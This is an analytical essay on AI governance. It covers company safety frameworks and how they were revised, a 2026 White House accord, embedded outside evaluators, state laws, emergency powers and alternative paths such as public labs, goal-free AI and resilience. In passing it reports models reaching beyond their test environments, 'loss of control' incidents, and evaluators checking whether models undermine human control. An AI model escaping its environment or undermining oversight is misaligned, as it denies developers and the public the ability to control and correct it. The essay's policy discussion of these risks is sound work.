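In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised President Biden that they would test models for dangers before release, let outsiders take part in the testing, and protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft. Nine more companies joined over the next year. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model parameters, 11 companies scored zero. Some of those may have had good security that they didn't describe, so the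 study is better evidence about openness than about safety.

OpenAI made a more specific promise in the same month. It said it would give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, to work out how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team the following May, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its share. This promise was unusually easy to measure, and keeping it would have required chips that the company's products also needed.

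Anthropic published the first full safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would understand the next level of danger before reaching it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that its current policy did specify which abilities would require ASL-4. The current policy lacked the detailed warning tests that the company had first promised.

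That episode counts partly in Anthropic's favour. The policy required stronger protections once a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, and Anthropic applied them, at some expense, when it could no longer rule that out. But it rewrote the part of its promise that could have delayed a release.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of the policy dropped the commitment in earlier versions to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models.

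OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the decision and remain more careful than the other developer. Google DeepMind describes the protections in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's precautions achieve little if others don't take them.

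All three changes have a respectable reason, which is that a company that stops alone loses influence and may not make anyone safer. But the changes also make each company's safety depend on its least careful competitor. Suppose six companies each have a 90% chance of keeping a costly promise. The chance that all six keep it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If every company would relax its rules as soon as one competitor did, there is a 47% chance that all six relax.

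Some revision was also inevitable, because people who wrote safety rules in 2023 were guessing about models that didn't exist yet. A rule that nobody could update would have become useless or harmful. But the company bound by the rule also approves the changes, usually when a new model is nearly ready to sell.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has responded by asking companies for new promises. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported. Trump ordered voluntary reviews in June, but the administration kept the framework for them confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked him on September 9 to publish it. They had a strong case, because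 outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a promise unless they know its terms.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is at least public. It followed a bad few months in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The leaders of those three companies signed, as did those of Google, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Each company agreed to have:

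- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

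The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By December 31, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the Accord before anyone outside it knew whether its controls worked.

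Each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a single testing method. They will meet regularly to develop standards. These meetings carry a legal risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI down.

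Nobody can sue a company simply for breaking the Accord, but there is an indirect route. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so when companies broke their published privacy promises. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. No one has tested whether a promise about model safety would count in the same way, and the commission would have to choose to bring the case.

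### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluation used to be very informal. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as pilots and said that evaluators needed formal arrangements. By May 2026, METR's role had grown to include reviewing Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version of its report as a result (METR, 2026).

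In September, Amodei and Altman both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, reports that as recently as October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. That fear is reasonable, but those secrets are often what an evaluator needs to know to judge a risk.

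Ten days later, Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Newer evaluators get much less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

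OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four assessors, with different jobs and different limits:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine human control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.
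- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects are useful, but they are not what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that Apollo must inform the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,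 none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure made it easy for the company to hide things.

Mother Jones is harsher and argues that an investigation isn't independent when the company being investigated has so much say over it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but its description of the terms matches the other accounts.

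Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, and investors still find the audits useful. But the law requires those audits, and since 2002 a public board has inspected the American firms that audit listed companies. An AI evaluator today can only publish its findings and hope that somebody else acts. If it is too critical, the company can decline to invite it back. According to Crowell & Moring, California took a step towards the financial-audit model in October 2026 with laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors.

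### Who can compel whom

The main binding rules come from state laws. California's SB 53 covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The duty to follow the framework matters most, since it makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the law doesn't require any particular commitment. Each company writes its own framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

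New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Arrangement | Who can compel whom | Main limit |
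|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nobody can compel the companies directly | No penalty for missing a deadline |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic can make METR redact narrow details | METR can publish but cannot order changes |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI can set their scope and restrict some of what they publish | Short projects, with no general check on OpenAI's promises |
| California SB 53 | State can fine developers that break their own frameworks or hide incidents | Developers write the frameworks |
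| New York RAISE Act | State can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation | Covers publication and reporting |
| Illinois SB 315 | State can require yearly audits | Audits start in 2028 |

None of these laws lets anyone stop a training run because it is too dangerous, a power Amodei now wants Congress to create. The Illinois audits will also begin after the period in which he expects danger from a swarm of agents. Anyone who accepts his timeline should be much less satisfied with the present laws than someone who expects AGI in 2050.

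Courts might be able to do more. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that their suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own leaders, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity.

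An injunction would be the strongest measure yet taken against frontier AI, and a judge could grant one without waiting for Congress. But laws against unfair business practices are an odd basis for deciding how fast a technology should develop, and a judge hears only from the parties to a case. The suit might also discourage executives from voicing their fears publicly. Companies are now being sued by people who think they are moving too fast and, in the antitrust cases, by people who object to their agreeing to slow down.

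### Emergencies and the people who decide

Deadline arguments often conclude that a few people must decide because there is no time for everyone to. Alexander Hamilton gave the classic version in the *Federalist* in 1788, arguing that one person could act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule applied similar reasoning to terrorism. They argued that legislators and judges should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency, because the executive knows more and acts faster.

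People who make this argument usually expect the emergency to pass and ordinary politics to resume. That is plausible after a flood, but less so if the decision is whether to build a system that nobody can switch off, because later voters could not correct a mistake. Hamilton and his successors also had an elected president in mind. The head of an AI company may be able to act quickly and may have the secret information, but voters can't remove him, and he profits from some of the choices. So even someone who fully accepts the case for emergency power has a reason to give it to the government rather than to Anthropic or OpenAI.

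In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that people wrongly treat thinking and quick action as opposites, when the thinking can be done before the emergency. A bystander who knows how to restart a heart can act within seconds because somebody worked out the procedure years earlier and the bystander practised it. Her larger examples include Switzerland, which built shelters for nearly its whole population, and Canadian communities that agreed in advance how they would help one another in a disaster. She thinks governments claim there is no time to deliberate so that they can escape limits citizens had already agreed on, above all the rule that Congress must authorise a war.

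Scarry's answer works best for emergencies that people can describe beforehand, such as cardiac arrest, which happens in a few familiar ways. An AI system might fail in a way that nobody has rehearsed, but some procedures would be useful across many kinds of failure. Officials could decide now who may order a data centre to disconnect from the internet, how that person would check the evidence and how quickly a court must review the order. They could practise the procedure twice a year. Companies would have to take part because only they know how their systems connect.

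Jonathan White, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, worries that leaders weaken democracy when they claim there is no alternative or no second chance, a problem that good preparation would not fix. In *Politics of Last Resort* (2019), he describes how European leaders repeatedly broke with normal procedures during the euro crisis. They claimed there was no alternative, which made it hard for opponents to propose one. *In the Long Run* (2024) adds that democracy depends on an open future, because people who lose a vote accept the result in the expectation of another chance. If leaders convince them that this is the last chance, they will find both losing and compromise intolerable.

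White's objection applies to people who want to stop AI as well as to those who want to race. A senator who believes that the next two years decide everything has little reason to respect a majority on the other side. But the objection can't show that a claimed emergency is false. If a model could escape within a year, Congress would have to act without the usual chance to try again. His argument is a reason to demand better evidence before accepting that there is only one option, and to keep emergency measures no broader than the danger.

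Declaring an emergency may not even produce action. In *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, Seifert observes that officials constantly hear that some catastrophe is two to four years away, and that they rely on a few close colleagues to decide what matters. Outsiders who press harder may lose access. He thinks offering officials a specific next step helps more, which is another reason to have the procedure ready.

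### What the public wants

Leaders who invoke a deadline often claim to act for a public that has no time to deliberate. Surveys give some idea of what that public would choose. When Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 to choose between two policies, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

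The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn about AI that exceeds human abilities. 64% thought nobody should develop it, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a pause, and "proven safe" is an easy phrase to agree with, so Gallup's question is the better test. Gallup at least told people that they would be giving something up, though it didn't mention China.

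Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

All three surveys predate the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of 2026, and respondents who had given AI little thought may change their minds. The surveys don't settle who should decide, but they make it hard to argue that the public has tacitly agreed to let companies set the pace. They also suggest that transferring the decision to a federal agency would satisfy few people unless someone could check the agency too.

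### Whether governments can move fast enough

In *The 30-Day problem*, an essay for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Enow discusses the Department of War's order to put new models into military use within 30 days. She asks whether democracies can match the speed of governments that don't need anyone's permission. She argues that this speed is partly an illusion, because systems that nobody may criticise keep their faults. She cites China's Covid-tracking apps, whose false alarms confined people who had no good way to appeal.

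She says decisions can be both fast and democratic. She proposes that elected politicians set the broad limits and let standing bodies of experts make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit. Temporary rules would let officials experiment before writing permanent ones.

The proposals are sensible, but Enow is too generous to the Department of War. She describes its plan as fast procurement "within guardrails" because existing law still applies. But Hegseth's board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and Congress has passed very little legislation on AI.

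Ojanen and colleagues asked their panel what would keep European rules up to date. Of the options offered, the clear favourite was enough money and staff for the authorities that enforce the AI Act, which 84% considered important. Flexible definitions and special testing zones for new products, which are debated much more in Brussels, were rated lower. Although the panel doubted that governments could keep up, 80% rejected continued reliance on self-regulation. One member recalled that AI companies had promised Britain early access to their models for testing and had not provided it.

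Only 29 of the 203 people invited took part over the two rounds, and hardly any worked in industry, so the percentages are weak evidence of what European experts in general think. Still, the answers are consistent with each other, because someone can think both that the government will act too late and that companies would do worse if they expected it never to act.

### Powers that expire, triggers and reviews

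Legislators who must act before they know enough can make the decision temporary. Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, but it gave most of the Act's powers a two-year limit and required a vote every six months on whether to keep them. MPs renewed the powers each time, but most of those still in force expired at the two-year limit in March 2022.

American experience is less encouraging, because an expiry date does little if the person who holds the power can extend it. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire after four years, then made 14 of them permanent. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed one concerning Iran every year since 1979.

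The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A simple majority of legislators could authorise emergency powers for two or three months. Extending them for another two months would take 60%, the next extension 70% and every later one 80%. In a full House of Representatives, that means 261 votes, then 305, then 348. After about half a year, 88 members could end the emergency powers by refusing to renew them. A government could win such majorities for a while in a real emergency, but it would find it hard to keep winning them.

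The effect of an expiry clause depends on which arrangement returns when the measure lapses. If Congress exempted companies from copyright or planning law until 2028, the ordinary rules would then return and the companies would have to justify a renewal. If Congress required safety tests until 2028, companies could return to the industry-led path by preventing a vote on renewal. Ackerman's rising majorities would make that even easier. Expiry clauses therefore suit exemptions and extraordinary powers much better than they suit basic safeguards.

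A trigger, by contrast, keeps a rule inactive until a stated event occurs. Anthropic's 2023 policy was a system of triggers, and its history shows their main weakness when the company they bind can rewrite them. A trigger in a statute would be harder to change, but it needs a measurement that people can't easily dispute. In the earlier example, a pause begins when AI has tripled the speed of AI research. Such a law would already require a pause if it used the top of METR's range for Anthropic, but not if it used METR's central estimate.

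Congress would have to choose between those readings in advance. It could also treat the trigger as met if a company withholds the evidence needed to measure it, so that companies couldn't avoid the pause by hiding evidence.

Mandatory review is the mildest of these tools. The AI Act requires the European Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year, but the Commission can leave the list unchanged. In the United States, Trump's AI task force could provide a similar review. On October 4, Trump gave it 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. The report is due around February 1, a day after the last of the Accord's deadlines, and could list which companies have hired an auditor, what access each auditor received and which board committees have met. If a company has missed its deadlines, Congress would then have to decide whether to put the Accord's promises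 into law.

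## Other paths that remain open on a short timetable

Anyone who argues for leaving AI companies in charge because time is short has to show that no alternative could be ready by the same date. Critics of the industry-led path have proposed public laboratories, AI with narrower abilities or no goals of its own, faster work on protective technology, and preparing the rest of society to withstand harm. Few of these would be complete by 2027, but several could begin immediately, and most don't require the companies to stop.

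### A CERN for AI

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because no European country could match the Americans or Soviets alone. Chatham House describes CERN's main job as providing prohibitively expensive hardware for research. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" make the same argument about chips. *Building CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is one of the more detailed plans. It proposes that European countries control the laboratory with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and that two independent expert boards check that the laboratory's work serves its mission. Governments would then make all four of the decisions that companies make now, at least for this laboratory's models.

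CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. At an assumed $60,000 each, the chips would cost $12 billion, which Europe could afford. But JUPITER, the large public supercomputer that Germany opened in September 2025, has only about 24,000 older-generation chips.

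Public money has also produced language models. In the same month, Swiss public universities released Apertus, a model trained on a state-owned supercomputer, along with its parameters, data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier. Apertus is useful to researchers and governments that want a model they can inspect, but it doesn't compete with the most advanced models.

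A new laboratory would take time to set up. Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* recounts that the physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory in 1949. CERN was legally established five years later and ran its first accelerator in 1957. CFG prefers a quicker legal form, the joint undertaking. In January 2018, the European Commission proposed one to buy supercomputers, and it existed before the end of that year. Construction can also be fast. Musk's xAI says it assembled 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days. A determined group of governments could perhaps train competitive models within two or three years, which would be too late for a 2027 deadline but early enough for a 2032 one.

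European governments have not shown that determination. Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* complains that the Commission's projects fall far short of what is needed, and points out that CERN's 12 founding countries signed a binding treaty. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a similar complaint from the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who think spreading computers around the continent isn't enough and want talent and equipment in a single centre.

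People use the name "CERN for AI" for very different projects. According to a reply quoted in the forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute, a think tank, found the name attached to 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects. Some would build frontier models, while others would only test them or secure computing power for Europe.

The difference matters because a public laboratory that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic adds another team to the race, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model more teams mean more risk. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes instead to merge the frontier efforts into one secure and transparent project. A merger would remove the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also put extraordinary power in one institution, and governments would have to persuade or force the companies to join. Public ownership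 alone would not make the project cautious or wise, since governments led the breeder reactor programmes for decades on a bad forecast.

Smaller countries have cheaper options. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that talk of a race harms these countries by making AI policy seem like a choice between America and China. It recommends supporting open models, enforcing competition law, and using public purchasing to build up local suppliers. Vietnam, for example, combines a national technology company, research on local-language models and foreign partnerships. A government can change its purchasing rules in a year or so. These measures would reduce a country's dependence on foreign companies but would not slow those companies down.

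### Narrow tools and AI without goals

Governments could also leave AI development to private companies but change what they build. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent at one task. A driverless car combines intelligence with autonomy, while the chatbots of early 2025 had intelligence and generality but could do little by themselves. Aguirre would let companies build systems with one or two of these properties, but not all three.

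To enforce this, he would cap training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that approach the triple combination. His cap is a thousand times higher than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Like theirs, it would allow more capable systems as algorithms improved, so somebody would have to keep lowering it.

Companies have since given general models much more autonomy, and customers now pay for agents that work alone for long periods. A law that would have prevented a product in early 2025 would now have to restrict one that many businesses use, which makes it harder to pass, as often happens when regulation is delayed.

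Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, proposes a different design called Scientist AI. One part would suggest explanations for what it observes and give each a probability, and another would use those explanations to answer questions. The system would have no goals and take no actions. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it with about $30 million from donors, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI raised that spring. Scientist AI remains a research programme, and nobody can say when it will produce something as capable as a frontier model.

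Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and block the action if that probability exceeds a set limit. Even with a limit of one in a million, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each just below the limit, would have about a 97% chance of causing serious harm at least once in a year. Keeping that chance near 1% would require a limit of about one in 365 million, and few people would trust any estimate that precise. The guardrail would therefore have to evaluate whole plans as well as single actions.

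People want agents, which is a problem for goal-free AI. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would beat tools commercially, because they do the work themselves and can learn from choosing their own actions. Anyone with a very good question-answering system can also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing what it says. So Scientist AI could replace agents only with legal backing and probably the cooperation of rival countries. Using it as a guardrail requires neither, so that use is more practical for the next few years.

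Narrow AI tools already provide benefits. The European weather centre put an AI forecasting model into regular use in February 2025, and biologists around the world use AlphaFold. These tools matter to the argument that people would die because of a delay to AGI. If narrow tools could provide half the life-saving benefits that people expect from AGI, delaying AGI by a year would lead to at most 30 million deaths instead of 60 million. The delay would then break even if it reduced extinction risk by 0.375 percentage points, rather than 0.75. Nobody has measured the share that narrow tools could provide, and it could be much smaller than half if curing ageing takes broad reasoning that they lack.

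### Building the protection first

Bostrom has argued since 2002 that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He calls this differential technological development.

The order in which technologies arrive matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new kind of weapon becomes available in 2030 and a defence against it in 2033, and that each unprotected year carries an expected loss of 100. The total expected loss is 300. Speeding up both by a year leaves the gap and the loss unchanged. Speeding up only the defence by a year reduces the loss by 100. Delaying only the weapon by a year has the same effect, but may need the agreement of every country that could build it, whereas any country can pay for the defence.

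Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) developed the idea into advice for people who fund research. They recommend three kinds of technology:

- safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, such as better methods of alignment
- defensive technologies, which limit the damage it does, such as vaccines
- substitutes, which provide similar benefits with less risk, as Scientist AI might

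Preparing for a danger with an uncertain date can also protect against a different one, as happened recently in cryptography. In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked researchers for cryptographic methods that could withstand quantum computers, although nobody knew when such computers would exist. It published the first three standards in August 2024. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, but that the newer standards were unaffected.

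But most computers still use the older codes. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that the American government and eight large technology companies are urging a rapid switch. A protective technology helps only once people install it, and getting them to do so is sometimes harder than speeding up its invention.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a political version of the idea in 2023 and called it "d/acc". The *d* stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants more secure software, cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and better ways to check information. He stresses decentralisation because a single authority strong enough to protect everyone could also control them. In 2025 he proposed a fallback in case these measures weren't enough. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international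 bodies renewed their permission each week, so that governments could cut the world's computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

Sorting technologies into protective and dangerous is hard, especially in AI. A model that finds a flaw for a hospital to fix could find the same flaw for a criminal. The model's release schedule can matter more than its purpose. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, recommends using the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a capability first appears and when almost anyone can get it. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, defenders have about that long to adapt. Giving defenders early access to a model could extend the period, with little downside for the public.

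In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that the dangers frontier models pose today will eventually come from open models running on ordinary computers. Four months is enough to patch a major operating system, but not to replace a hospital's old equipment or design and test a vaccine. Such defences would also do little if a model escaped its maker's control during training.

### AI as a normal technology

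In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue against AI deadlines. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but gradually, and they expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They think no company or country will win by reaching AGI first, because the benefits depend on what everyone else does with the technology.

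In this argument, AI changes society in four stages. Researchers improve AI's methods, companies turn them into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations rearrange themselves around them, which is the slowest stage. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. It took about 40 years to learn that electric power could be sent wherever it was needed, and to redesign buildings, training and labour law accordingly.

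Unreliability also slows adoption. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of models from three leading companies rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Standard benchmarks give the same score to an agent that always succeeds on the same 70 tasks out of 100 and one that fails unpredictably on 30% of them. A company can hand those 70 tasks to the first agent, but somebody has to check all 100 if it uses the second.

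Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering and maintaining it, and estimates that writing the code is perhaps a third of the total. If AI makes that third ten times faster, the whole job still takes 70% as long. Even instant coding would make engineers only 1.5 times as productive. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is above the 1.5 limit, though the low end of METR's range is below it. If the central estimate is right, either coding is a larger part of AI research than of ordinary software work, or AI has begun to speed up the rest of the work too.

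### Resilience as a policy

If the benefits arrive slowly, the dangers might too, but the two researchers do not claim this about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accept that an attacker can use a new model the day it appears. They dispute that governments should respond by controlling who gets powerful models. Nuclear inspectors can track enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent material, and other countries can match a frontier model within months. They prefer resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Their recommendations include:

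- AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids
- payments to people who find and report software flaws
- better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and tracking of dangerous materials
- public early-warning systems, and funding for the agencies that run them

Most of these measures would help against any attacker, with or without AI. Earlier tools that found software flaws far faster than people could were freely available, and security researchers made them a mainstay of defence. Some of the work has started, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing and an OpenAI grant programme for cybersecurity, though Narayanan and Kapoor call these efforts insufficient. A payment scheme can begin within months, but protecting thousands of hospitals will take years, and they admit that the American government is bad at work that needs many agencies to cooperate.

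The resilience plan therefore also has a deadline problem. Its defenses would be ready soonest against dangers that people already understand, such as cyberattacks, and would help least against an AI system that nobody can control. Companies would also still decide how fast AI develops and what it is for. Resilience supplements the industry-led path more than it replaces it, which is mostly what its supporters intend.

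### How the argument has fared in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded some points and held to others. In May, they and three colleagues criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for about $900. Google had not released the code, and the single prompt ran to thousands of lines. But in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, the two acknowledged growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

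In his July speech, Narayanan said the framework holds unless a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, breaks the pattern. He doubted that self-improvement would lead automatically to superintelligence, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Clinical trials, for instance, often take 10 to 15 years. He also said that AI does best at tasks whose results are easy to check, and seemed nowhere near matching the human ability to connect distant ideas.

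The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November weakened that last claim. In a letter quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Levent Alpöge described steering Claude towards a combination of two different ideas, after which Claude supplied dozens of steps that astonished him, including a surprising choice for the length of a chain of mathematical transformations. The creativity was not the AI's alone, since Alpöge contributed the original combination, but the AI came much closer than "nowhere near" implies. The proof did not undermine the distinction about checking or Acemoglu's similar argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the same distinction, arguing that improvements to AI can also be tested.

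By September, Narayanan thought a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, was a better target for regulation than computing-power thresholds. He expects people to remain a bottleneck in AI research and thinks they should, because that keeps them in control. This is close to the reasoning behind Amodei's waiting period. Both men would restrict the same activity, though they disagree greatly about how near the danger is.

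In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk raised the simpler objection that a change on the scale of electricity still seems rather abnormal, even if it takes decades. Narayanan replied that individuals, businesses and policymakers should all take AI seriously. If he is right that its effects will take decades, the rival deadline becomes much less pressing, and someone worried about lives lost to delay should spend more effort on faster trials and better hospitals than on the next model. Slow adoption across the economy will offer little protection, however, if he is wrong about self-improvement.

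### Comparing and combining the paths

The timings below are rough judgements, and assume that governments start now.

| Path | Time needed | Ease of reversal | Need for rivals' cooperation | Who holds power | Deadline it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-led path | Already running | Harder as investment grows | None | Companies and investors | Rival, cost of delay |
| Pacing | Months, if Congress acts | Easy to repeal | Needed for delays longer than the lead | Companies, then regulators | Danger |
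| Treaty | Probably years | Hard, since two governments hold vetoes | Essential | American and Chinese governments | Danger |
| Public laboratory | Two or three years at best | Moderate | Needed for an international merger | Member governments | Rival, policy window |
| Narrow or goal-free AI | Tools exist, Scientist AI unknown | Easy for tools, harder for bans | Needed for a lasting ban on general agents | Developers, or regulators under a ban | Danger, part of the cost of delay |
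| Protective technology first | Months for software, years for vaccines | Easy | None | Many funders and builders | Danger |
| Resilience and adoption | Months to decades | Easy | None | Public bodies and users, with companies still setting the pace | Misuse, cost of delay |

If a Chinese company would gain a decisive advantage in 2027, only the existing American companies, and not a new public laboratory, could gain it first. But those companies haven't finished working out how to handle a danger that arrives in 2027, so already being in operation doesn't make them ready for it.

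The comparison also changes if paths can be combined. In the earlier example, the industry-led path gave a 60% chance of being ready for a loss of 100. Suppose resilience alone would give only a 30% chance, but adding it to the industry-led path would raise the chance from 60% to 68%. Adding resilience would then be worth up to 8, even though it is the weaker path on its own. Advocates who reject each alternative because it couldn't do the whole job alone overlook this possibility.

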